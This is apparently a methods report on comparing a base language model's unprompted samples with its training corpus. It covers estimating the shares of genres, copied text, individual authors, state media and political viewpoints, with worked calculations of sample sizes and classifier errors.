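An index should weight each source as training did, including repeats. The Pile's index seems to do this, because it has the same number of documents as the copy that Elazar and colleagues examined. Over 60% of the documents in that copy were duplicates, mainly because the developers had deliberately repeated some sources. The combined index for OLMo 2 leaves out midtraining sources that were already in the pretraining data, so it doesn't count the extra passes over them. It also includes assistant training data, which a base model isn't trained on. The separate index of the pretraining mix is a better choice for the base model.

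If the index has the wrong weights, the analyst can count the phrase in each source separately and combine the rates:

r = Σ wᵢ rᵢ

where rᵢ is the phrase's rate in source i and wᵢ is that source's share of the training tokens. For OLMo 3, this means using the weights of the 5.9-trillion-token mix, not those of the 9.3-trillion-token pool it came from. Versions of the mix can also differ. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* page lists a dataset labelled "5.5T" for the 32-billion-parameter model.

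*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) compares two counts of how often pairs of terms occur together, one from the search tool of Elazar and colleagues and one from the batches of text used to train an early OLMo model. The slope of one count against the other was 0.94, which suggests that a search index can be close to the text a model was trained on. The search tool's counts were slightly higher because it included pairs that appeared anywhere in the same document, while training splits long documents into separate sequences.

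#### Phrases that mean different things in different contexts

Phrases are less reliable as markers of viewpoint than of genre. Opponents of the US estate tax often call it the "death tax", but supporters of the tax may mention the term to criticise the wording, and a news report may quote both sides. If 60 of 100 random matches oppose the tax, 25 are neutral and 15 support it, a higher count in the samples could mean more opposition or just more discussion of the tax. Longer phrases are usually less ambiguous but rarer, so they require more samples. If no phrase is both clear and common enough, it is better to use a common phrase only to find relevant texts and then label each text's position.

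### Telling copied text from new text

A genre can be over-represented because the model often writes new texts in it, or because it has memorised a few documents and keeps reproducing them. Long exact matches with the corpus can help tell these apart, but short matches can't because they are common in ordinary human writing.

*Infini-gram* measured how long the matches between human text and a training corpus tend to be. It used documents from The Pile's validation set, after removing training documents that overlapped too much with the validation and test sets. At each token, it looked for the longest run of immediately preceding tokens that also occurred in the training set. The median run was 6 tokens and the average about 8 (own conversion from the paper's slightly different measure). A ten-token match in a model's output is therefore no sign of copying. The matches OLMoTrace displays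 average 10.4 tokens, even though it selects for long and unusual ones.

Much longer matches are hard to explain by chance. At the 1.69 nats per token used earlier, a typical passage of more than about 17 tokens would be expected to occur less than once in a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens (own calculation). But some genres, such as software licences, legal notices and prayers, repeat whole paragraphs, so a single cutoff for all genres would count this ordinary human repetition as copying by the model.

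A program can use a suffix array to find the longest match from any point in a sample with a single search. It looks up all the text from that point to the end of the sample. That text is almost never in the corpus in full, so the search ends between two neighbouring suffixes in the sorted list, one of which shares the longest possible beginning with the text. For example, "to be honest" would fall between rows 5 and 6 of the table above, and both neighbours match its first two words. OLMoTrace repeats this search from the start of every word and discards matches that lie inside longer ones.

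Another measure is the share of a text that occurs in the corpus. Xu and colleagues take every 50-character passage that starts at a word and calculate

η = (passages found in the corpus) / (all passages)

They use this to check whether test questions have leaked into web data, and call a question clean if η is below 20% and dirty if it is 80% or more. To use η on samples, the analyst should set a separate cutoff for each genre, based on human documents in that genre that are not in the training data and are cut to the same length as the samples. If only 2% of these recipes have an η above 40%, for instance, 40% is a reasonable cutoff for recipes.

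Suppose 100 of 10,000 samples are recipes, compared with 60 of 10,000 corpus documents, and 30 of the 100 are above the cutoff. The model then generated only about 70 new recipes. If few of the corpus recipes are copies of each other, copying accounts for most of the excess, and the model generates new recipes only slightly too often. The copied recipes still belong in the effective mix because the model produced them, but it makes sense to report them separately.

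The sampling method also affects how much a model copies. Liu and colleagues gave several models the first 50 tokens of human documents and let them continue. Larger models had slightly longer matches. Always taking the most likely token led to longer matches than human text has, and more random sampling shortened them. A test at temperature 1 will therefore tend to find less copying than users see at low temperatures, and human text shouldn't be the only comparison for its results when measuring how much a model has memorised.

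A text with a low η may still be copied. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name breaks an exact match, leaving only short fragments that many files share. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on 7-token passages, but on passages of more than 15 tokens it was about 30 to 45 points worse at ranking the true source near the top. Code that a model has copied and lightly edited would therefore appear new. Replacing every name with the same placeholder in both the samples and the corpus would restore many of these matches but require a new index.

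## Estimating the share of individual authors

George Orwell's share of a training corpus can mean the share of documents that he wrote, that name or quote him, or that are written in his style. A corpus might hold a dozen copies of *1984* and a hundred thousand pages that mention it. If an analyst measures one kind of share in the samples and another in the corpus, the ratio between them can therefore take almost any value.

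A base model can reproduce passages Orwell wrote, and it can also write a new essay with the byline "By George Orwell". Orwell didn't write the new essay, although a text with that byline in the corpus is probably his. It makes sense to compare generated bylines with bylines in the corpus, and copied passages with the same passages in the corpus, and to report the two results separately.

| Meaning of the share | How to count it in the corpus | How to count it in the samples |
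|---|---|---|
| Written by the author | Bylines, web addresses, book metadata, passages from known works | Generated bylines, long matches with known works |
| Names or quotes the author | Name counts, attributed quotations | The same counts |
| In the author's manner | Style attribution | Style attribution with the same tool |

Every method of counting an author's text in the corpus misses some of it. Counting by byline can miss copies of an article, because a website that copies it may drop the byline. Counting by web address includes everything on a novelist's own blog, even the readers' comments, but nothing that the novelist published elsewhere.

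Name counts are easy to get from a corpus index, but they are a weak guide to how much of a person's writing a model has learned. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the writers of 15,136 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference. They also counted how often each reviewer's name appears in Dolma 1.7 near the name of a major machine learning conference. This count had a correlation of only 0.31 with how often Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the reviewer. The correlation may be weak partly because Dolma is a different corpus from Fable's training data, which isn't public.

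### How well style attribution works

Given only the text, Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of the conference reviews and 31% of recent Reddit comments. Desai and colleagues report that it did far better with well-known writers, identifying every story by authors with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads but only 4% of stories by authors with no profile there. It also did better with longer texts, naming the author of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. A 500-token sample has only about 375 words, which puts it in the shorter group.

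The model was instructed to give its best answer even when unsure, so it names an author for most texts, whether or not it recognises the style. On the public texts, answers with a stated confidence of at least 25% were right 87% of the time. An analyst should count only answers that meet a confidence cutoff, and apply the same cutoff to corpus documents.

These error rates are for human writing and are probably higher for generated text. Desai and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, then asked it who wrote them. For 166 of the users, the model had rated the username as familiar and had recognised the user's real comments. It named the right user from at least one of the two imitations for only 45% of these 166 users.

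Attribution also depends on subject matter. Given only five topic keywords from a recent research paper and asked to name two people working on the problem, Opus 5.5 named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, it did so 53% of the time. Given the full text and asked to name the author, it was right for 76% of the papers. A sample about state surveillance could therefore count as Orwell's manner mainly because of its topic. Before attributing samples, the analyst can at least delete names and citations from them and from the corpus documents.

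A model may also identify an author by recognising a memorised passage rather than the author's style. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) tested models on passages of 20 to 50 words and reports that Llama 3 seemed to use text memorised in training. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by training a separate small model from scratch on the works of each of eight authors. Each model predicted new text by its own author better than text by the others. An analyst could score every sample with all eight models, but one of them will always score best, even when the sample resembles none of the eight authors. Comparing their scores with those of a ninth model trained on ordinary documents would show whether any of the eight is a good match.

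### The limit set by rarity

Most authors are too rare to turn up in any affordable number of samples. If an author's true share is s, the chance of finding none in n samples is

(1 − s)ⁿ ≈ e^(−ns)

If an author's share of the model's output is s, the chance that n independent samples include none of the author's texts falls to 5% when ns is about 3. So if an author appears in none of n samples, the 95% upper bound on the author's share is about 3/n. With 10,000 samples, the bound is 0.03%, or one text in about 3,300. This assumes that the analyst would recognise the author every time. If the method catches only 45% of the author's texts, the bound rises to 0.07% (own calculation).

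Project Gutenberg makes up 0.03% of The Pile's documents, which is right at the limit of what 10,000 samples can detect. If an author wrote one in a thousand of its books, about one sample in 3.1 million would begin with that author's writing, and a 95% chance of seeing such a sample would require more than nine million samples (own calculation).

If an author's corpus share is 0.003%, a model could produce that author's writing at almost ten times that rate and still have a 5% chance of producing none in 10,000 samples. Finding one text narrows the estimate little, because the 95% interval for the author's share of the model's output then runs from about 0.00025% to 0.056%, a factor of 220 (own calculation).

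The same limit applies to any rare category, and pooling authors helps, as pooling rare phrases does. If 500 Victorian novelists each have a share of 0.001%, their combined share is 0.5%, and 10,000 samples should contain about 50 of their texts. This gives a usable estimate of the group's share, but not of the share of a single novelist such as Dickens.

### Which names follow a fixed phrase

For individual authors, it works better to supply a phrase that calls for a name, such as "in the words of", and see which names follow. The corpus figure comes from two index counts:

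share of a name after the phrase = count of "in the words of [name]" / count of "in the words of"

For the model, the analyst can sample many continuations of the phrase and count the names, or calculate a name's probability directly by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each token of the name. The direct calculation takes a single pass through the model and works even for a name that follows the phrase once in a million times, so the 3/n limit no longer applies.

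Suppose the phrase occurs 400,000 times in the corpus and "Shakespeare" follows it 4,000 times, or 1%. Suppose "Shakespeare" also comes first in 180 of 10,000 continuations from the model, or 1.8%. The model's rate is then 1.8 times the corpus rate, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 2.1 (own calculation). Both counts should include variants such as "William Shakespeare" and "the Bard".

The context has to match too. In the corpus, the phrase usually occurs in the middle of a document, after text that makes some names more likely than others, but a model given only the phrase will predict the next words as if the phrase opened a document. One solution is to take several hundred held-out documents that contain the phrase, give the model the text of each up to and including the phrase, and average the probabilities it assigns to each name. The analyst can then compare these averages with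 how often each name came next in those documents. Because the documents supply the text before the phrase, this comparison leaves out any difference in what the model would have written there, which may be part of what the analyst wanted to measure.

A ratio of 1.8 means that the model favours Shakespeare too much after "in the words of", but not necessarily that it quotes him too often overall. If the model used the phrase half as often as the corpus does, "in the words of Shakespeare" would be slightly rarer in its unprompted output than in the corpus. Comparing two names removes the effect of how often the model uses the phrase. If Austen's ratio is 0.6, the model favours Shakespeare over Austen three times as much as the corpus does after this phrase (own calculations).

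The ratio also can't measure how much text by Shakespeare the model produces. Writers quote some people far more than they reprint them, and they credit Einstein with many lines he never wrote. A byline phrase such as "Written by" comes closer to measuring authorship, but it mostly covers journalists and bloggers. Trying several phrases helps, because an excess that appears after only one may come from a single stock quotation.

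### Memorised books

Some authors can look over-represented because the model has memorised their books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They moved a 100-token window through each book, gave each model the window's first 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%.

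By this test, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. The probability was at least 50% for 43% of the Harry Potter text, but for only 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey. The results also depend on the model. Llama 3.1 had memorised 49% of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek and Qwen models of similar size had memorised 4% and 6%.

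Duplication probably explains much of the difference between books. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an assistant version of Llama 3.1 to recite books and tested it on 32 from Project Gutenberg. How closely it reproduced a book had a correlation of 0.5 with the book's number of Goodreads ratings, a rough stand-in for the number of copies online. The base model, tested on nine of the books without any fine-tuning, also reproduced the popular ones much better than the obscure ones. The ordinary assistant version reproduced hardly anything.

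Duplicates can inflate an author's ratio in two ways. First, book metadata may list one copy of a novel while web pages in the same corpus contain hundreds of long excerpts, so the estimated corpus share is too low and the ratio too high. Searching the index for passages from the novel fixes this. Second, using long matches to find an author's text in the samples favours text the model has memorised. Even if a model began passages from Harry Potter and Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* equally often, nearly all the long matches would be with Harry Potter, and Kadrey would seem almost absent because the model soon departs from his wording.

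These experiments give the model a piece of the book first, so they don't measure how often it would recite the book unprompted. Cooper and colleagues used a search for highly probable text to get Llama 3.1 to produce almost all of the first Harry Potter book from the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D". If one unprompted sample in a million started that way, a batch of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of containing the opening (own calculation).

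Text that matches a book may not be the author's own words. Phi 4, a model that wasn't trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. They were widely copied quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often short matches arise without memorisation by testing the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on Wikipedia articles from its training data and on newer ones it could not have seen. The model reproduced 10-token endings from the new articles about 24% as often as from the old ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent recall was just predictable text. For a living author, work published after the model's training is a good control of this kind.

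Requiring a perfect match misses memorised passages that differ slightly from the original. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured how much of *The Great Gatsby* the largest Llama 2 model had memorised. Allowing up to five token edits in a 50-token passage added 1,606 passages to the count. For 80% of these, the probability of an exact match was zero. A typical difference was a space after a dash. Long matches with a few edits allowed are therefore the best evidence that a sample contains an author's own text.

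### Institutions as authors

Governments, companies and churches also write text that others republish, and this text is often common enough to measure. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, an open corpus of web text. Their reference set had 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an official Communist Party study app.

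They counted the five-word sequences in each document and compared the counts with those of the reference articles by cosine similarity, which is 0 when no sequences are shared and 1 when the proportions are identical. They treated a similarity of at least 0.2 as a match. By this measure, 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, contain state-coordinated text, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24% depending on the keyword.

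The 1.64% is the share of documents that contain such text, and the state may have written only a small part of each. If a script has 400 distinct five-word sequences and a document has 10,000, the document just reaches the 0.2 threshold when it quotes the whole script, although the script makes up only 4% of it (own calculation).

Identifying documents by web address would have given almost the same total but mostly different documents. According to the project's page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, Chinese government domains supply 1.65% of the documents with reliable addresses. But Waight and colleagues found that only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news domain. The rest were on sites whose addresses don't indicate any link to the state.

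To look for the same text in commercial models, the researchers picked 20-word phrases typical of the state articles and gave the models the first ten words. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from CulturaX. This is good evidence that the models had trained on such text, but it doesn't show how much of the models' output resembles it.

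An unprompted test is feasible here because the share is well above the detection limit. If a base model trained on the Chinese part of CulturaX matched its corpus, about 164 of 10,000 samples would contain state-coordinated text, give or take 25 (own calculation, using full documents rather than ones shortened to sample length). To get enough Chinese text from a mostly English model, the analyst would need to prompt it with neutral Chinese openings, and the result would apply only to the model's Chinese output.

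Matching finds copied wording, so it would miss new text that takes the state's side. Waight and colleagues further trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on scripted articles, then gave it standard assistant training in English. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates had a weaker effect.

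The method should work for other governments if the analyst has enough of their text to match against. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) provides 118 million state media articles. It labels outlets by type using the State Media Monitor's classification, so an analyst could count each type separately.

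## Estimating the share of viewpoints

To count viewpoints, the analyst needs a classifier that identifies what each text argues. Matching wording, as Waight and colleagues did, is not enough. Researchers call this task of identifying what a text argues stance detection. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (2025) defines it as determining the attitude a text expresses towards a particular target, such as a policy or a claim.

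### Fixing the question and the positions

A viewpoint's share can be estimated only for a specific question, such as how much of the text is left-wing or how much supports stricter migration rules. These two questions can have quite different answers, and the same text can be left-wing on one issue and right-wing on another. An overall left–right label covers every political topic, which gives more texts to count, but it doesn't show which issue a difference comes from. A single-issue label is easier to define and check, but few texts discuss any one issue.

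The definitions also have to cover texts that present more than one side. *IssueBench* (2025), which measures slant in text that language models write on request, uses a scale from 1 to 5. A text gets a 1 only if all of it presents one side, and a 2 if roughly 90% of it presents that side. An essay supporting a carbon tax with one paragraph on the objections would get a 2. With only three labels (support, oppose and neutral), it would get the same label as an essay that ignores the objections.

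The neutral category causes the most trouble. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026) instructs its classifiers to label a text neutral if it has no discernible stance, is unrelated to the target, merely reports information, or is too ambiguous. This definition works for replies in an argument, but nearly every document in a training corpus is unrelated to any given issue, so a soup recipe would get the same label as a balanced article about carbon taxes.

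Ceron and colleagues avoid this in their labels for single issues by classifying separately whether a text discusses the issue and which side it takes. Even relevant texts often take no side. When annotators labelled 200 documents that resembled statements about eight policy issues, they found between 132 and 174 neutral on any one issue.

An estimate should include both the share of texts that take a side and how those texts split between the sides. Suppose political texts are twice as common in a model's samples as in its corpus, with the same split between left and right. The representation ratios for left-wing and right-wing text are then both 2, and reporting only the left-wing ratio would make the model appear to lean left.

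### The most detailed study so far

In a study first posted in 2025 and since revised, Ceron and colleagues labelled random documents from The Pile, RefinedWeb, and OLMo 3's two main training mixtures, Dolma 3 Mix and Dolmino. They also labelled the data for two stages of OLMo 3's assistant training.

Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled each document as left, right or neutral, with a prompt to look for partisan terms, agreement with party positions, and one-sided coverage. If one label was partisan and the other neutral, the document got the partisan label. If one was left and the other right, it got Gemma's label. On news articles that people had already labelled, this ensemble recognised 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. Each model alone recognised only about half of the left-leaning articles.

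By these labels, 3.84% of the documents in Dolma 3 Mix lean left and 2.17% lean right, a ratio of 1.77. The ratio was between 1.66 and 2.55 in all the pretraining corpora. The first version of the study classified OLMo 2's data with a single Llama model and found 2.8 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones in the main mixture. The change of classifier could account for some of the difference.

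As a check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents by news outlet. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of Dolma 3 Mix and right-leaning outlets 0.20%. This supports the finding that left-leaning documents are more common, but not the size of the gap, because their list had 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones. The count also misses blogs, and in the first version of the study, right-leaning documents came from blogs more often than left-leaning ones did.

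They then measured support for eight policy issues in both the corpora and the models. For the models, they used 239 statements from voting advice applications, websites that help European voters find the party closest to their views. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) describes how this questionnaire works. Each statement goes into a prompt that asks whether the model agrees. The researchers sample 30 answers for each wording of the prompt and use word lists to sort them into agreement and disagreement. The table gives the number of statements per issue and the documents in The Pile that take a side. Some statements count towards more than one issue, and the percentages were calculated for this report.

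| Policy issue | Supporters count as | Statements | Pile documents for | Pile documents against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | left | 32 | 1,061 | 313 | 77% |
| Liberal society | left | 44 | 2,697 | 887 | 75% |
| Expanded social welfare state | left | 38 | 971 | 447 | 68% |
| Open foreign policy | left | 25 | 792 | 559 | 59% |
| Restrictive migration policy | right | 16 | 459 | 533 | 46% |
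| Law and order | right | 19 | 1,140 | 1,568 | 42% |
| Liberal economic policy | right | 55 | 611 | 1,680 | 27% |
| Restrictive financial policy | right | 29 | 378 | 1,046 | 27% |

Finally, they calculated the Pearson correlation, r, between each model's stances on the eight issues and those of its training data. r is 1 if the plotted stances lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

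| Model | Training data | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 base | Dolma 3 Mix | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 base | Dolmino | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Falcon | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The result for Pythia is not statistically significant. The average is 0.88 with the three assistant-trained versions of OLMo 3 and 0.84 without them (own calculation). Ceron and colleagues conclude that the models closely reflect the political content of their data, but note that a correlation doesn't show that the data caused the models' stances.

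### Why the correlations are weak evidence

The correlations are evidence that models and corpora tend to fall on the same side of an issue, but they reveal almost nothing about whether a model reproduces the corpus's proportions, because r stays the same if the model exaggerates every lean by the same factor. If a model trained on The Pile were 1.5 times as far from an even split as the corpus on every issue, the correlation would be exactly 1, even though support for environmental protection would rise from 77% to 91% and support for liberal economic policy would fall from 27% to 15% (own calculation).

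Training can make an imbalance in the data larger or smaller without reversing it. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained base models further on survey answers in which one group's opinions made up a known share, from 0% to 100%. When they tested Llama 3.1 on rewordings of the political questions it had trained on, its answers were on average 12 percentage points more lopsided than the data. On questions that the training hadn't covered, they were about 5 points less lopsided. These experiments didn't test pretraining itself.

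A shift to one side also barely affects the correlation. If a model were 10 percentage points further left than The Pile on every issue, r would be 0.99. A high correlation requires little more than consistent partisanship. A model that supported all four left-wing policies and opposed all four right-wing ones, each with equal strength, would reflect none of the differences in views between issues within each group. It would still correlate with The Pile at 0.90, slightly above the average that Ceron and colleagues found (own calculations).

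The corpora are also too similar to tell from the correlations which one a model trained on. Their average correlation with each other is 0.96, and The Pile and RefinedWeb correlate at 0.997. Since the OLMo 3 base model correlates with Dolma 3 Mix at 0.92, and Dolma 3 Mix correlates with The Pile at 0.953, the model must correlate with The Pile at no less than 0.76 (own calculation). OLMo 3 correlates with The Pile more strongly than Pythia does, even though only Pythia trained on it.

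*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) used more questions, 32 about US Supreme Court cases, but had the same problem. The researchers found corpus documents by keyword and had a language model rate how strongly each one supported the court's decision. Two assistant versions of an early OLMo model correlated with their own pretraining corpus, Dolma, at 0.63 and 0.57. But six of the eight models tested, including GPT-4o, correlated significantly with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR, regardless of which corpora they had been trained on. The larger Llama 3 model correlated with RedPajama at 0.53 and with the opinions of Democratic voters at 0.48, a difference that was not statistically significant.

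Ceron and colleagues also found that law and order has the weakest stance in both the training data and the models, as one would expect if models copied the strength of a stance as well as its direction. But this is only one issue, and their stance classifiers were least precise on it. About 31% of the labels they assigned for it were wrong, compared with 23% on average.

### Why questionnaires suit base models badly

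Base models continue text, but a questionnaire requires them to answer questions. Liu and colleagues gave three base models multiple-choice opinion questions and recorded the option with the highest probability. This was the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set, so Liu and colleagues don't interpret the answers as opinions.

Ceron and colleagues may have less of this problem because their prompts ask for agreement instead of a numbered option. They still report that base models answer less consistently than assistants, even when the prompt is written as text to continue. The OLMo 3 base model had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight issues, and Pythia had none on four. Many of Pythia's answers were also invalid, so its correlation of 0.66 is poor evidence that the model departs from The Pile. Assistants can be unreliable too. Weeber and colleagues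 tried fifteen models and kept only the six that passed more than half of their tests for consistency across wordings.

Even consistent answers may not match what a model writes. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) compares the opinions that models state directly with the slant they add when they improve people's social media posts, and finds a correlation of only 0.41. For example, the models state a positive opinion of atheism but tend to make posts about it more negative.

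The corpus and model figures are also in different units, since the first is a share of documents and the second is a rate of agreement with a set of statements. If 77% of documents favour environmental protection and a model agrees with 85% of the statements in favour of it, the eight-point difference has no clear meaning. A different set of statements could give a different figure for the same model.

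### Studies of free text from base models

Very few studies from 2025 and 2026 classify viewpoints in text that base models write freely, and none of those described here compares unprompted samples with the model's own training corpus.

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, come close to measuring the share of viewpoints in models' samples. They asked base and assistant models from eight families, including OLMo 3, to name a promising way to deal with climate change, using 64 wordings of the prompt and 50 samples for each. They then sorted the answers into 48 topics. This measures which solutions models bring up, which is related to viewpoint but isn't a position for or against anything. They also use the base models as the baseline for measuring how much diversity assistant training removes. They chose this over a real corpus because a corpus would differ from the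 samples in other ways, such as how people selected the documents. They argue that base models are already a compressed version of their training data, so the full loss of diversity is probably larger than what they measured. That is plausible, but it would need to be tested by comparing the base models' samples with the corpus.

In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) used the same measure of sentiment to score human and generated book reviews. They took ten Goodreads reviews for each of 742 books and had five models, including a base version of Llama 2, review the same books. The average score for a book ranged from 0 to 1 among human reviewers but was mostly above 0.85 for the assistant version of Llama 2. Wu and colleagues attribute the narrower range of scores mainly to assistant training.

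Their design would work for viewpoints if three problems were fixed. They prompted for a review of a named book, so the results don't show how often a model would praise books unprompted. They could only assume that the Goodreads reviews were in the training data. They also removed generated reviews to which another model assigned too low a probability, which could have removed unusual opinions.

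Anyone could run a stance classifier on the unprompted texts that Kwon and Zou have released. But the results would describe assistants rather than base models, and most of those assistants have no public training corpus to compare with.

### Comparing samples with documents directly

OLMo 3 has everything the direct comparison needs: a base model, its training mixture, and a published prompt for the classifier. The analyst would proceed as follows:

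1. Draw unprompted samples from the model and random documents from the training mixture, and cut both to 500 tokens.
2. Remove code and mathematics from both, as Ceron and colleagues did.
3. Run the same classifier on both sets, first for left, right or neutral, and then for each policy issue.
4. Compare how often the texts take a side and how they split between the sides.

The published 3.84% and 2.17% are useful only for planning, because an opinion piece's position is sometimes clear only near the end, and such a piece will look neutral after the cut. Relabelling 10,000 samples and 10,000 documents would take about five hours on one graphics processor (own calculation), based on the roughly 24 hours Ceron and colleagues needed for 100,000 documents.

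The number of samples is a more serious limit, because about 94% of texts take no side. If a model matched Dolma 3 Mix, 10,000 samples would contain about 384 left-leaning texts and 217 right-leaning ones. The ratio is 1.77, and the standard error of its logarithm is

√(1/384 + 1/217) ≈ 0.085

which gives a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 2.1. The table shows how the interval changes with the number of samples. The last column gives the smallest excess in the left–right ratio that the analyst would have an 80% chance of detecting, if the corpus ratio were known exactly (own calculations throughout).

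| Samples | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | 95% interval for the ratio | Smallest detectable excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 38 | 22 | 1.0 to 3.0 | 112% |
| 10,000 | 384 | 217 | 1.5 to 2.1 | 27% |
| 100,000 | 3,840 | 2,170 | 1.7 to 1.9 | 8% |

With 10,000 samples, the analyst could usually detect a model ratio of 2.25 instead of 1.77, but not a ratio of 1.9. The corpus sample must be large too, because if it also had only 10,000 documents, the smallest detectable excess would rise from 27% to 40% (own calculation).

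Estimating the share of viewpoints on a single issue takes many more samples. Among about 300,000 documents from OLMo 2's main mixture, Ceron and colleagues found 5,356 that took a side on liberal society, which covers civil rights and gender equality, and 1,001 that took a side on restrictive migration. At those rates, 10,000 samples would contain about 179 and 33 such texts. The estimated share in favour would have a margin of error of 6 percentage points for liberal society and 17 for restrictive migration. Detecting a 10-point shift in the share favouring restrictive migration would take about 57,000 samples (own calculations).

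Most of the computing time goes into texts that have nothing to do with politics. To save time, one can generate the first 100 tokens of each sample and finish only those that might be political. The corpus documents must go through the same screen, because it misses some political texts with unpolitical openings.

Prompting the model about politics would take even less effort, but it would measure the viewpoints that follow the prompt rather than their share of the model's unprompted text. A prompt such as "The problem with immigration is" already leans to one side, and even samples from a balanced prompt can't show differences in how often the model raises the issue unprompted. Prompts are reasonable for measuring the split on a rare issue, as long as they come from real documents that discuss it. The analyst can cut each document just before its author takes a side, let the model continue,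 and compare the continuations with the originals.

### When the classifier recognises one side more easily

The classifier of Ceron and colleagues recognised 59% of left-leaning news articles and 75% of right-leaning ones. If the same recall applied to all of Dolma 3 Mix, and there were no other errors, the true ratio would be

1.77 × 0.75 / 0.59 ≈ 2.25

so the corpus would lean further left than the labels suggest (own calculation). Ceron and colleagues also say that they may have underestimated the left-leaning share. The adjustment of 27% is as large as the smallest excess that 10,000 samples can detect, so an analyst who corrected only one side of the comparison could create a convincing gap out of nothing.

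If the classifier's recall is the same for samples and documents, it cancels out when the analyst divides the model's ratio by the corpus's. But on generated text, recall may fall more for one side than for the other. Suppose the classifier recognises only 45% of left-leaning samples but still 75% of right-leaning ones. A model that matched its corpus perfectly would appear to have a left-to-right ratio of 1.35, against 1.77 for the corpus, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that training had moved the model to the right (own calculation).

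Neutral texts mislabelled as partisan can matter just as much, because there are so many neutral texts. If the classifier mislabelled 1% of them, these errors would make up about 0.94 percentage points of the 6.01% of documents it labelled left or right. Without the errors, the left-to-right ratio would be 1.3 if they were all on the left and 3.1 if they were all on the right (own calculations). There is some reason to expect errors on the left, because the prompt lists "estate tax" as a left-leaning term although it is also the tax's ordinary legal name. The news articles can't be used to estimate how common such errors are among neutral texts in general, because a neutral article about Congress is much easier to mistake for a partisan one than a recipe is.

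Names of parties and politicians are another likely source of error. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, found that language models labelled political statements differently depending on which party the statement came from. People in the original experiment showed this bias only for extreme parties, but the models also showed it for centre-left and centre-right parties. If a base model's samples mention parties more often than its corpus does, the same arguments could therefore be labelled differently in the samples and the corpus. The analyst can test for this by swapping the party names in a few hundred texts and counting how many labels change.

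The confusion-matrix correction can handle both unequal recall and false partisan labels if the matrix has a row for neutral texts. Choosing the hand-labelled test samples purely at random is inefficient. If the recall figures above are right, only about 3% of the samples the classifier labels neutral lean left, so 500 of them would contain about 14 missed texts (own calculation). It is better to label several hundred samples that discuss politics, whatever leaning the classifier assigned them, and a smaller random set of the rest. The annotators should include people with different political views.

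## Separating a shift in genres from a shift in viewpoints within genres

A view can be more common in a model's samples than in its corpus even if each genre expresses it as often as in the corpus. For example, this happens if news articles express the view more often than forum threads and the model generates too many news articles. A model that generates the right proportion of news articles could produce the same total if its forum threads were slanted toward the view. To tell these cases apart, the analyst needs a genre label and a viewpoint label for every text.

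### Splitting the gap into three parts

The share of texts that express a view is a sum over genres:

corpus share = Σ aᵢ vᵢ

sample share = Σ πᵢ uᵢ

As before, aᵢ is genre i's share of the corpus and πᵢ is its share of the samples. Both have to be shares of documents, because measuring the corpus share in tokens would create a false shift in genres. The new terms are vᵢ, the fraction of genre i's corpus texts that express the view, and uᵢ, the same fraction for its samples.

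To split the gap, write πᵢ as aᵢ + (πᵢ − aᵢ) and uᵢ as vᵢ + (uᵢ − vᵢ), then multiply out. One of the four products is aᵢvᵢ, which adds up to the corpus share. Subtracting it leaves

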